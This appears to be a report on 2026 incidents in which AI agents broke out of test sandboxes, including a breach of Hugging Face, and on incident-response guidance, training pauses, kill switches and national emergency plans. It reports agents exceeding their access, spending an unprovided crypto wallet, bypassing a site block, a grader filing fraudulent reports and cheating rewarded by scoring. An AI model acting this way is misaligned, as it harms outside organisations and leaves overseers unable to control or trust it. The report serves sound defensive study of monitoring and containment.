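Labs already use many of these barriers and restrictions, several of which failed in 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all acknowledged that their models accessed real computer systems without authorisation during research or security tests. Some of these incidents came to light within days, while others took months.

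### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into computers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which customers could already use. The other was a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure the limits of their abilities. The models worked as agents in a sandbox that had no direct internet access but did have a controlled route for obtaining software.

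On 8 July, agents got past this boundary and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tests, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of its production system. AFP reported in August, citing METR's investigation, that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, saw some internal data and copied four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. The repairs still took its security team two weeks, according to a lawsuit California later brought against OpenAI, described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

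Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company's AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion earlier that week. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events and reported the attack to law enforcement. It could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not whose agents they were. It suspected that they used either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or a freely downloadable model that had no safeguards.

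The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research systems, where agents had gained extensive control. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored. The two companies compared their findings on 20 July, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, which it announced on 21 July.

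OpenAI therefore connected the attack to its own agents nine days after it started and 12 days after the agents reached the internet. The alert that led to the discovery was about activity inside OpenAI, not the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken much longer to make the connection.

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. It also acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before the two teams spoke.

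### The warnings before the attack

Around 26 May, 46 days before the July attack, an internal OpenAI team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages with others through an unapproved channel. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about agents probing the research network. Staff traced the activity to a test, and those on call advised that it didn't need to stop.

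The agents' activity then overloaded a shared service, which failed on 4 July. Investigators found the next day that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI shut the service down, repaired the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again a day later, through a flaw OpenAI had not known about.

So the monitoring worked at least some of the time, but staff didn't treat what it found as an emergency. In a test that asks agents to break into computers, staff can easily dismiss a break-in alarm as a sign that the test is going to plan. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI made this mistake on 27 June. OpenAI says its incident-response managers did not realise in early July how much the agents were communicating. It accepts that, with hindsight, some early signs could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before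 Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these signs as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

The delay may also have affected how the agents behaved. OpenAI trained the research model while agents had access to the unapproved channels. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, argued in September that automatic scoring had probably rewarded successful cheating. If a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it gives the agent full marks, and training then makes cheating more likely. A gap in isolation during training can therefore affect a model's behaviour after the lab has closed the gap.

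OpenAI blames an unusual combination of circumstances. Some test tasks were impossible, the models kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned work. But in May, agents had also faced impossible tasks and looked for ways around their limits, so this combination may be less rare than OpenAI suggests.

### How long containment took

On 20 July, OpenAI stopped the test, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and cut the research environment's outgoing connections. By 23 July, it believed it had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked away the weights. It ended training and use of the model itself on 25 July. Four days later, staff found another version from the same family still in light use.

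OpenAI therefore needed nine days to find every version in the family, even though all of them were on its own hardware. Finding copies outside the company would have been harder. A lab can save much of this time by keeping an accurate list of where each version of a model is running.

Hugging Face faced a different delay when commercial AI models blocked its requests to analyse the attack, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the days it would usually take. These restrictions had slowed a defender while the attacking agents were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security users. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a suitable model ready before they need one.

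### The other cases

An OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, according to SBS News (September 2026). ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* describes the agent as doing research rather than taking part in a hacking test. For 84 days, the government had no reason to check what the agent had seen or close the gap it had used.

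OpenAI has since published many smaller cases. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under a new disclosure framework in September. By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them.

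On 26 June, an agent paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it. Its written reasoning shows that it questioned whether it had permission, then decided the money was effectively abandoned. OpenAI found out in September. In another June case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. The AI model grading the work marked some of the resulting answers correct, which is the kind of mistake Bengio warned about.

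Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during security tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). The disclosure came at least three months after the earliest of these tests. Mousicos (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* that it also came soon after OpenAI's announcement.

Google and Meta had similar failures. The Indian Express reported Google's in September, and Google attributed it to a faulty test set-up that had left its model connected to the internet. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems and changed them. The Information had already reported the breach.

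The only figures on how often agents break their limits come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Of 122 test runs, 10 (about 8%) contained a total of 19 unapproved actions, according to Business Standard (August 2026). CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

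Incidents continued into the autumn. On 20 September, an agent escaped its limits during a training session at OpenAI. Five days later, the company announced a pause in training its most advanced models. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation. The software company Cohere said in October that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

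The table gives the known dates for the main cases, all in 2026. The delays are calculated from those dates.

| Event | Discovery | Who discovered it | Those affected told | Public disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Attack found by 16 July; link to OpenAI found 20 July | Hugging Face found the attack; OpenAI found the link | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days to find the link; 10 days to OpenAI's disclosure |
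| OpenAI agent accesses Medicare portal, 18 June | Unknown | Unknown | 10 September | September | 84 days to notification |
| OpenAI agent spends cryptocurrency, 26 June | September | OpenAI | Unknown | Mid-October | 67–96 days to discovery; about 110 days to disclosure |
| OpenAI agent escapes in training, 20 September | By 25 September | Unknown | Unknown | By 25 September | At most 5 days to disclosure |
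| OpenAI grading model submits false reports, 6 October | By 16 October | Unknown | Unknown | By 16 October | At most 10 days to disclosure |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | At least 3 months from the earliest test |
| Meta model breaches a company, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August | Unknown |
| Google model accesses outside systems, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September | Unknown |
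| Unapproved actions in UK AI Security Institute tests, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 5 August | Unknown |

So many dates are unknown that the labs are hard to compare. OpenAI exposed its slow response by publishing detailed dates for the Hugging Face case, whereas outsiders have little basis for criticising a lab that publishes few dates. OpenAI also fills much of the table partly because it has disclosed so many cases.

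The table probably also makes recent detection look faster than it is. By mid-October, OpenAI could have disclosed a June incident that took three months to find, but not an October incident that would take as long. The short delays at the bottom of OpenAI's list may reflect better monitoring, since the company says it now monitors all training and evaluation traffic of this kind. But nobody can tell until there has been time to find any autumn incidents that take longer to detect.

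### How many cases remain unpublished

The published cases are a small part of what labs are investigating. By 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity and was still searching about 50 petabytes of data for further cases, according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. OpenAI had kept the records it needed to reconstruct what happened, but it expected the search to take months.

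Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The report relies on unnamed sources, and many of the incidents may be minor. California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times and disclosed only 27 of those incidents. No court has tested the claims. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that every major lab faces the same problem.

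### What the failures have in common

Google, Meta and Anthropic all said that a mistake in setting up a test had left their models connected to the internet. Checking for a live connection before each test would be an easy way to catch this. OpenAI's failure is more worrying because its barrier was in place and the agents found unknown flaws in it, although California's lawsuit alleges faulty configuration there too. Either way, a single barrier isn't enough for agents that can search for weaknesses over several days.

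The computers in these cases had at least an indirect connection to the internet, so the cases don't show how well an air gap works. They do strengthen the argument for running hacking tests behind one, since a wrong setting can't connect a machine that has no link to the internet.

Mistakes can also happen at outside testing partners. Meta said that Irregular, a firm that tests models for it, had accidentally given Meta's model internet access. Specialist testers can find dangers that a lab misses, but the lab then depends on the tester's network and monitoring. The lab and the tester may each assume that the other has checked the connection.

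Outsiders also revealed several incidents. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems, and The Information reported Meta's breach before Meta confirmed it. A group of independent researchers revealed another OpenAI case, and Gizmodo reported that OpenAI then said standards for sharing such incidents were overdue. OpenAI found some cases itself, including the cryptocurrency payment, but often months later. An affected organisation may notice an intrusion sooner because it sees unexpected activity on its own systems, whereas the lab has to pick out the same agent from thousands working normally.

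Published accounts rarely contain enough detail to establish causes with confidence. The security company Manifold examined 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 and found a full explanation of the root cause for fewer than a quarter, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Manifold sells AI security products, so it benefits from concern about AI security, but its finding fits the gaps in the table.

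### From hacking tests to automated research

Most of the serious breaches happened in cybersecurity tests, where agents had instructions to break into computers and often had fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. OpenAI says the protections in its products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Agents that improve training code have much less reason to attack anyone, so the 8% rate in the British tests is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary research.

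The Medicare and hospital data cases are closer to everyday research because, in both, an agent got past a restriction to obtain information it was looking for. An automated research system searches for information constantly, and it is rewarded for finishing tasks that may turn out to be impossible. It also runs many agents for long periods, which gives rare behaviour more chances to occur.

None of these incidents was an intelligence explosion. OpenAI believes that the agents at Hugging Face were trying to solve their assigned tests, not to gain independence from the company. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how an AI system would behave if it deliberately tried to escape for good. Such a system might hide its activity much more carefully, so noticing it could take longer than the delays in the table.

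Across Manifold's 59 incidents, the median time from an agent's first harmful action to public disclosure was 70 days. If progress were ten times faster, a lab would make almost two years of progress at today's pace in those 70 days, and three months' worth in the nine days OpenAI took to connect its agents with the attack. AI can shorten part of the delay, as it did for Hugging Face's investigators. But on 27 June, OpenAI staff let the test continue even though the company already had an alarm and an explanation of where the activity came from.

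## A lab's emergency response plan, step by step

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide during an alarm whether to stop a test. With an emergency response plan, a lab makes as many of these decisions as possible in advance, before anyone is under pressure to keep a particular project going.

The most detailed official advice is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published on 16 October 2026 by the US standards institute (NIST), an intelligence agency (NSA) and the government's cyber defence agency (CISA). The guidance is voluntary, but *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyer's commentary in National Law Review, predicts that it will become the benchmark for judging whether a lab's precautions were reasonable.

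The guidance's title uses the term "super intelligence" because a recent executive order directed federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The guidance therefore covers today's agents, whether or not they outperform people.

### What the guidance covers

The agencies count a significant uninstructed breach of the operator's limits as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the lab. An unauthorised payment or an unapproved message to a stranger could qualify. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might find an open route to the internet and report it instead of using it.

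The agencies don't treat an event as a control incident if an attacker tricked the agent with hidden instructions, because they count the agent's actions as instructed. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company calls this exclusion a blind spot. The exclusion is useful for working out causes later, but in the first hour staff may not know whether an attacker is involved, so a lab should start with the same steps either way.

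The guidance contains ten practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practice | What a lab would do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Limit what each agent can reach, and build ways to stop agents quickly |
| Prepare | 2. Organisational readiness | Score the severity of incidents, run drills, and assess risks before training or testing |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Define each agent's boundary, and plant decoys that reveal an agent outside it |
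| Detect | 4. Secure monitors | Keep agents away from the logs, and attack the monitors to find their weaknesses |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Save the weights, test environments and records of what agents did |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the agents involved, pause similar ones, and cancel any logins they obtained |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Rebuild from clean copies, and check every barrier before restarting |
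| Report | 8. Affected parties | Tell everyone whose systems the agents compromised or exploited |
| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal duties, then share further details voluntarily |
| Report | 10. The public | Publish details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

The agencies advise labs to assume, when designing their controls, that agents will often find and exploit mistakes, which is realistic after the escapes of 2026. But labs still have to work out many of the details themselves. For instance, they are supposed to score the severity of each incident, but the agencies leave a common scoring system to future work, so two labs could rate the same escape quite differently.

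### Decisions to make in advance

The guidance recommends that a lab start or resume training only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. But a person on duty should be able to stop any run without permission or fear of punishment for a false alarm. Lifting the stop can take longer and need more signatures. If the lab saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, it can continue training from the same point later, so a brief unnecessary stop mostly wastes some computing time.

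Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures could develop faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The guidance therefore calls for automatic shutdown of the agents involved, and recommends a policy for when a monitor fails or is tampered with.

The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a system of this kind that OpenAI has built. Every research job has its own identifier, and the software running the model must get permission from Control Room before it produces output. If someone has stopped the job, permission is denied. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails, all requests are blocked until it recovers, though in November this applied only to research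 on the most advanced models. Another AI model monitors each advanced model in training and can trigger a stop.

The 35 seconds start when a person or automated system decides to intervene, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem. An agent producing 500,000 tokens in eight hours would write about 600 more in 35 seconds, enough for several commands. Stopping the model's output may not stop programs that its agents have already started, and it wouldn't affect a copy of the weights running elsewhere.

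Letting one AI system supervise another is also risky. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone. METR's president had told Congress that labs rely almost entirely on AI monitors because agents produce too much data for people to read. A reasonable compromise would let an AI monitor impose a stop but never lift one.

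The plan also has to specify what to stop first. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends working out beforehand what staff can isolate without breaking essential services, and the consequences of doing nothing. Isolating a single machine may not be enough, because an agent can use many connected services, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* points out. In a breach, it makes sense to cut outside connections and cancel logins first, then stop the agents involved and pause similar ones. The training run also has to stop if it might be rewarding the behaviour. The machines that keep the logs should stay on.

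Investigators may not be able to recreate an incident, since a model can respond differently to the same situation. A lab therefore needs time-stamped records that agents can't alter, including records of blocked actions. It also has to decide how long to keep them. According to TechRadar, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia, and the company didn't discover it for 72 days. By then, a lab that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had little left to examine.

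People should check the most important facts themselves, and the agencies recommend cross-checking with models from outside the family that caused the incident. A model from the same family might share the faults it was investigating. Keeping a dangerous model's weights as evidence creates another copy to protect, so the plan should name a specific secure location for it.

A contact list should separate information sharing from incident reporting, as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) does. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among labs, researchers, governments and civil society. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. Affected organisations need something more practical, such as a timeline and a list of what the agents reached. The agencies recommend providing these details even if the agents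 only passed through an organisation's systems on the way to another target. TechRadar objects that the guidance addresses labs and offers little to their victims. The criticism is partly fair, since notification helps only if the recipient knows how to respond.

The guidance recommends that, before resuming work, a lab rebuild affected systems from verified copies, repair the flaws and check that its monitors, connection limits and shutdown controls function. Staff would also replay the incident to see whether the improved controls would have caught it. This is a useful minimum, but a replay would have missed the unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents used in July after the company's repairs, so a lab also needs to test its defences with new attacks.

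OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models repeatedly trying to reach the live internet or escape their security boundaries. This is a demanding test, but success could itself cause an incident. The agencies recommend using AI systems as attackers only where actions beyond the test couldn't harm critical systems, so connecting the test network to an imitation internet would be safer.

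If the incident happened during training, recovery also risks teaching the model to hide the behaviour. For example, if a monitor catches a model cheating and the lab trains the model to stop triggering the monitor, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. The guidance recommends recovery methods that neither reward the original behaviour nor make future cases harder to detect. This may mean returning to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared and correcting the faulty task or scoring program.

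A drill can show whether the plan works. NIST plans to use tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary emergency. Labs need to rehearse more than the technical response, because a lab could contain a model and still face panicked customers or a government demanding immediate access to the model. Axios reported on 9 October 2026 that the labs' "day after" planning also concerns how the public and politicians would react.

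### How the 2026 pauses worked

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their work in 2026, which gives some evidence of what labs do when stopping is expensive. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* gives the length of its August pause, and Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the scope of Anthropic's pause.

| Pause | What stopped | How long | Known terms for restarting |
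|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and the largest planned training run of this kind | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Stronger security, monitoring and alignment |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use by the most capable models | 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Unknown |
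| Anthropic, date unknown | The first stage of training for new advanced models | Six weeks | Unknown |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two reasons for the August pause, the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's Critical threshold for hacking. The pause is the closest precedent for a response to a capability jump because OpenAI acted partly on a finding about capability, before Astra had caused a known incident. However, the attack had already given OpenAI a strong reason to stop.

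Despite the safeguards OpenAI added in August, a research model again gained limited access to the internet during training, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models, and later said the halt lasted 11 days. The Insider reported that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

The scope of OpenAI's September pause was sensible because it focused on the most capable models and included their use of tools, through which they can affect other systems. The condition for restarting was much weaker, because an outsider could not check whether it had been met. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026) that OpenAI would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Cutting the internet connection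 is at least a specific change that an auditor could verify.

OpenAI also made the final judgement itself, even though it was losing time to competitors. Its safety advisory group may review such decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to some of the resources the company's researchers use.

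Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the assessors but argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give outsiders the access employees have. Apollo Research, one of the four, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. A four-month assessment is too slow to determine whether an 11-day pause should end, but assessors who already know the systems could give an opinion within days. Before an emergency, the plan would have to give them a formal role in the restart decision.

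Anthropic, by contrast, told TechCrunch that it had decided on its six-week delay independently of any security incidents, according to an account of proposals by OpenAI. If so, a lab will sometimes slow down without first suffering a breach. But outsiders can't tell whether the delay made the next model safer without knowing what Anthropic was waiting for.

### Pause pledges and safety cases

None of these pauses shows that a lab would stop for several months while a competitor moved ahead. Anthropic revised its policy in February and no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead.

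One reasonable argument for the change is that if the most careful lab stops by itself, the others may take the lead. But several labs could each use the same exception and keep going together. It is also hard for a lab to judge whether it is ahead, because labs keep their newest models for internal use. A company that had just made a large capability jump might have the lead its policy requires for a pause, yet be unsure whether a rival had an equally capable unreleased model.

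OpenAI has proposed shared standards that would reduce this problem. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want labs to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. They argue that common rules would avoid penalising the labs that take more precautions. Their proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would play.

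The proof could come from a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, since new and unexpected behaviour can appear at each level of AI capability.

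For example, a lab might claim that agents in a training run can't steal the weights. It would support this with tests of the network boundary, limits on outgoing data, and evidence that the monitor detects attempted theft. The argument might depend on the model being unable to find certain kinds of software flaws. If later tests showed that it could find them, the safety case would no longer justify continuing the run, even if every barrier had held so far.

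By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. This could make the aspiration enforceable, since Control Room can refuse jobs. The requirement's value depends on how carefully reviewers check each safety case. A lab running thousands of similar jobs would be tempted to reuse an old one without checking whether its assumptions still applied.

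### Whether a well-behaved model would trigger the guidance

A jump in a model's scores is not a control incident under the federal definition if the model follows every instruction and stays inside its sandbox, so the sections on shutdown, recovery and notification would not apply.

Two careful labs could disagree about whether the jump was a near-miss. A lab could argue that it was if the barriers had been tested only against weaker models, since an escape would then be reasonably foreseeable. But the agencies describe near-misses as events that can reveal gaps in controls, and an excellent test score may not reveal one.

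The preparation stage is more useful here. The agencies recommend a structured risk assessment before training, testing or deployment begins, whether or not anything has gone wrong. But one assessment can cover several runs, so if a lab assessed ten runs in advance and the third produced a jump, the remaining seven could go ahead under an assessment based on the old forecast. A lab can prevent this by making each assessment expire when a model exceeds a stated level of capability.

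OpenAI's proposed thresholds would apply directly to a well-behaved model, but they might miss a sudden jump in capability. The company prefers to base them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at research through such reasoning while its perplexity barely changed.

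### An invented example

In this invented example, a lab is two-thirds of the way through a reinforcement learning run. It tests a checkpoint on 200 AI research tasks that would each take a skilled person about a week. The lab had forecast a score of 45%, with a likely range of 35% to 55%, but the model completes 82%. Chance would explain a difference of only about five points either way. No agent has broken a rule.

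Any result above the forecast range triggers the plan. Within the first hour, the person on duty saves a checkpoint and pauses the run. Nobody may copy the model or give it to the lab's research agents, but the older agents continue working. Security staff check the logs for a breach. If they find one, they must cut connections and look for missing copies before doing anything else. Security staff also save the test results and the exact software used to produce them. Only people on a short list learn the score, since the news itself would interest competitors and spies.

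Staff spend the rest of the first day checking whether the jump is real. With the lab's standard testing software, the model completes 71% of the tasks, so some of the apparent improvement came from better tools. Staff then write 40 new tasks, in case the model had seen the answers to the original ones during training. The model completes 28 of them, or 70%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 84%, but even 56% is above the forecast.

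The safety case had assumed a score below 60%, so the lab can't use it to restart the run. By the end of the day, senior leaders extend the pause, and the lab sends the government a confidential note with the result, the uncertainty and the restrictions in place, but no details of the training method. The federal guidance doesn't call for this note because there has been no control incident. The lab sends it anyway because officials may need more time to prepare than the lab needs to decide.

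Keeping the model away from research makes that time more valuable, because a model with a high test score doesn't speed up progress until it starts doing research. While the freeze holds, the lab's research continues at roughly its old pace, although a competitor might be close to the same discovery.

Over the first three days, staff and outside assessors test the model for dangerous abilities on an isolated network. To check whether the existing monitor can still supervise the model, they instruct the model to misbehave in 100 trial tasks without marking those tasks for the monitor. The monitor catches 81 cases, compared with 95 for the previous model. It now misses almost four times as many, so the lab can't rely on it to make wider use safe.

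By the third day, rumours are circulating. The lab tells its employees what they may discuss and answers questions from officials. It also publishes a short statement confirming an unexpected test result and a temporary pause, without claiming that the model is harmless or that an intelligence explosion is under way. Staff drafted most of the statement during an earlier exercise, because writing it now could start a dispute about whether to admit the jump at all.

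For the rest of the two weeks, 50 agents running the new model work on copies of real research projects behind an air gap. Engineers improve the monitor until it catches 96 of 100 new trial cases. The assessors find no sabotage, but they report that researchers can't yet explain several of the model's best experiments. The lab keeps those results out of its main code until someone can explain them.

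The leaders still have to decide whether to complete the final third of the training run. The safety case for doing so depends on predicting how capable the finished model will be, and the previous forecast was off by 37 percentage points. They therefore let training resume in short stages, with the same tests after each stage. Training stops automatically if the model exceeds a new forecast, and the leaders don't give the model to the research agents yet.

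Going two weeks without the new model loses the lab two weeks of progress at the old pace if the model would have doubled the speed of research, and 18 weeks if it would have made research ten times as fast. A competitor's announcement on the tenth day would make the delay harder to defend, so the plan should state beforehand whether such an announcement can shorten the tests.

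## National emergency plans for an AI crisis

After receiving the lab's confidential note in that example, government officials would have to judge how serious the result was, agree on who was in charge, and prepare in case the lab's precautions failed.

A national emergency plan needs a body that watches for warning signs and knows enough about AI research to recognise them. It also needs a rule for declaring an emergency that specifies what evidence is required and who decides. Without one, officials could spend the first days debating whether an unexpected test score concerned them. The plan must also name a lead agency, since several departments could claim responsibility for an AI crisis, or each could assume that another was in charge.

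The lead agency relies on technical staff who are on call and can assess a lab's evidence within hours. A government can't easily hire such people during a crisis, when the labs want them too. Other officials tell the public what has happened and what, if anything, to do about it. Recovery may take longest, because it includes restoring damaged services, searching for surviving copies of a model and deciding when to lift restrictions.

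The US administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 partly covers emergency planning for an AI crisis. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) judged it a high-level blueprint that left open questions about how to carry it out and who had the authority.

### Two proposals compared

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes three hypothetical emergencies for the US government: a research system escapes control, a foreign state steals a model's weights, and a published model helps people make biological weapons. For each, it examines how officials would find out, how the news would reach someone senior, and what that person could do.

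In the first scenario, a model has already made a lab's research two to three times as fast. Its successor makes it ten times as fast, and the lab's leaders refuse to slow down because a competitor may be close behind. Within days or months, the system is far better at research than the best human scientists, and few staff understand its experiments. The opening of this scenario no longer seems far-fetched, since METR found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled.

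News of the danger could easily get lost inside the government. A junior official might hear from a worried lab employee and not know whom to tell. A senior official might hear the same report and dismiss it, because skill at AI research doesn't sound like a threat to national security when nobody has been hurt.

Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt development of the system, secure its weights, and bring AI and security experts together in the first 48 hours. They expect the United States would then probably nationalise the most dangerous AI development and explore a verifiable agreement with China. The 48-hour plan depends on officials having the legal power to order a halt. The later steps are so large that a government would need to consider them long before a crisis.

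A year later, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) published a RAND report on loss of control alone, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. The table pairs each 2024 recommendation with the closest one from RAND.

| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | Somani and colleagues, 2025 | Main difference |
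|---|---|---|
| Regular government interviews with lab staff | More information sharing, including tracking of computing resources | RAND adds a source that doesn't depend on what staff choose to tell |
| A hotline staffed by AI security experts | Disclosure channels and protection for whistleblowers | Very similar |
| Government auditors stationed in labs | Standard tests, and possibly mandatory reporting | Auditors can look for themselves |
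| An AI emergency preparedness unit | None | Only the 2024 proposal creates an office |
| Briefings and training for officials | A shared definition of loss of control, with criteria for detecting it | RAND wants agreement on what to look for |
| Government plans with agreed triggers | Escalation protocols written by labs | Who writes the plan |
| Regular government drills | Regular exercises run by labs | Who practises |
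| Security for weights before models become dangerous | Security for weights and research methods | RAND adds methods |
| Clear duties for each agency | Better coordination between labs, safety institutes and departments | Coordination doesn't put anyone in charge |
| International talks, red lines and fast communication | International coordination | The 2024 version is more specific |
| None | Rapid, flexible containment, and research into better methods | Only RAND covers it |
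| None | Safety cases, alignment work, a stronger safety culture and secure design | Only RAND covers it |

The 2024 proposal puts most of the work inside the government. It would create an office, modeled on the White House's pandemic preparedness office, to forecast capabilities, write plans and alert the president. Somani and colleagues leave escalation protocols and containment mainly to the labs, which can act fastest. But a lab's protocol covers only its own systems. If a model copied itself to another company's computers, someone would have to call that company, and RAND's recommendations don't assign this job to any particular agency.

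RAND's report is stronger on containment. Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds very little work on what to do once a system is outside human control, and proposes planning for resilience as well as containment, so that infrastructure and institutions are ready if containment fails.

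### Planning without a forecast

Both proposals concentrate on particular emergencies, and a real one may be quite different. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020. When COVID-19 arrived, the preparations for influenza didn't suit a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue for a different method, already used in defence and homeland security. Planners identify what a government would need to be able to do across many different crises, without estimating how likely each one is.

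The method starts with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI. For each class, the planners choose three questions, which they call axes, each with two possible answers. For loss of control, the questions are whether access to the capability is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has already begun to improve itself.

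Three such questions give 2³ = 8 combinations, so the four classes give 32. The planners look for a scenario to fit each combination and, if several fit, choose the most severe. The library contains 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both figures). This method produces a wider spread of scenarios than choosing them freely would. Twelve of the 15 scenarios behind an older US planning list were about terrorism, which skewed the list towards capabilities for dealing with it. The choice of axes can also introduce bias, but other people can see which axes were chosen and object.

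The planners then list 65 capabilities a government might use. Each combines an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. Raters assess each capability against each scenario on five criteria.

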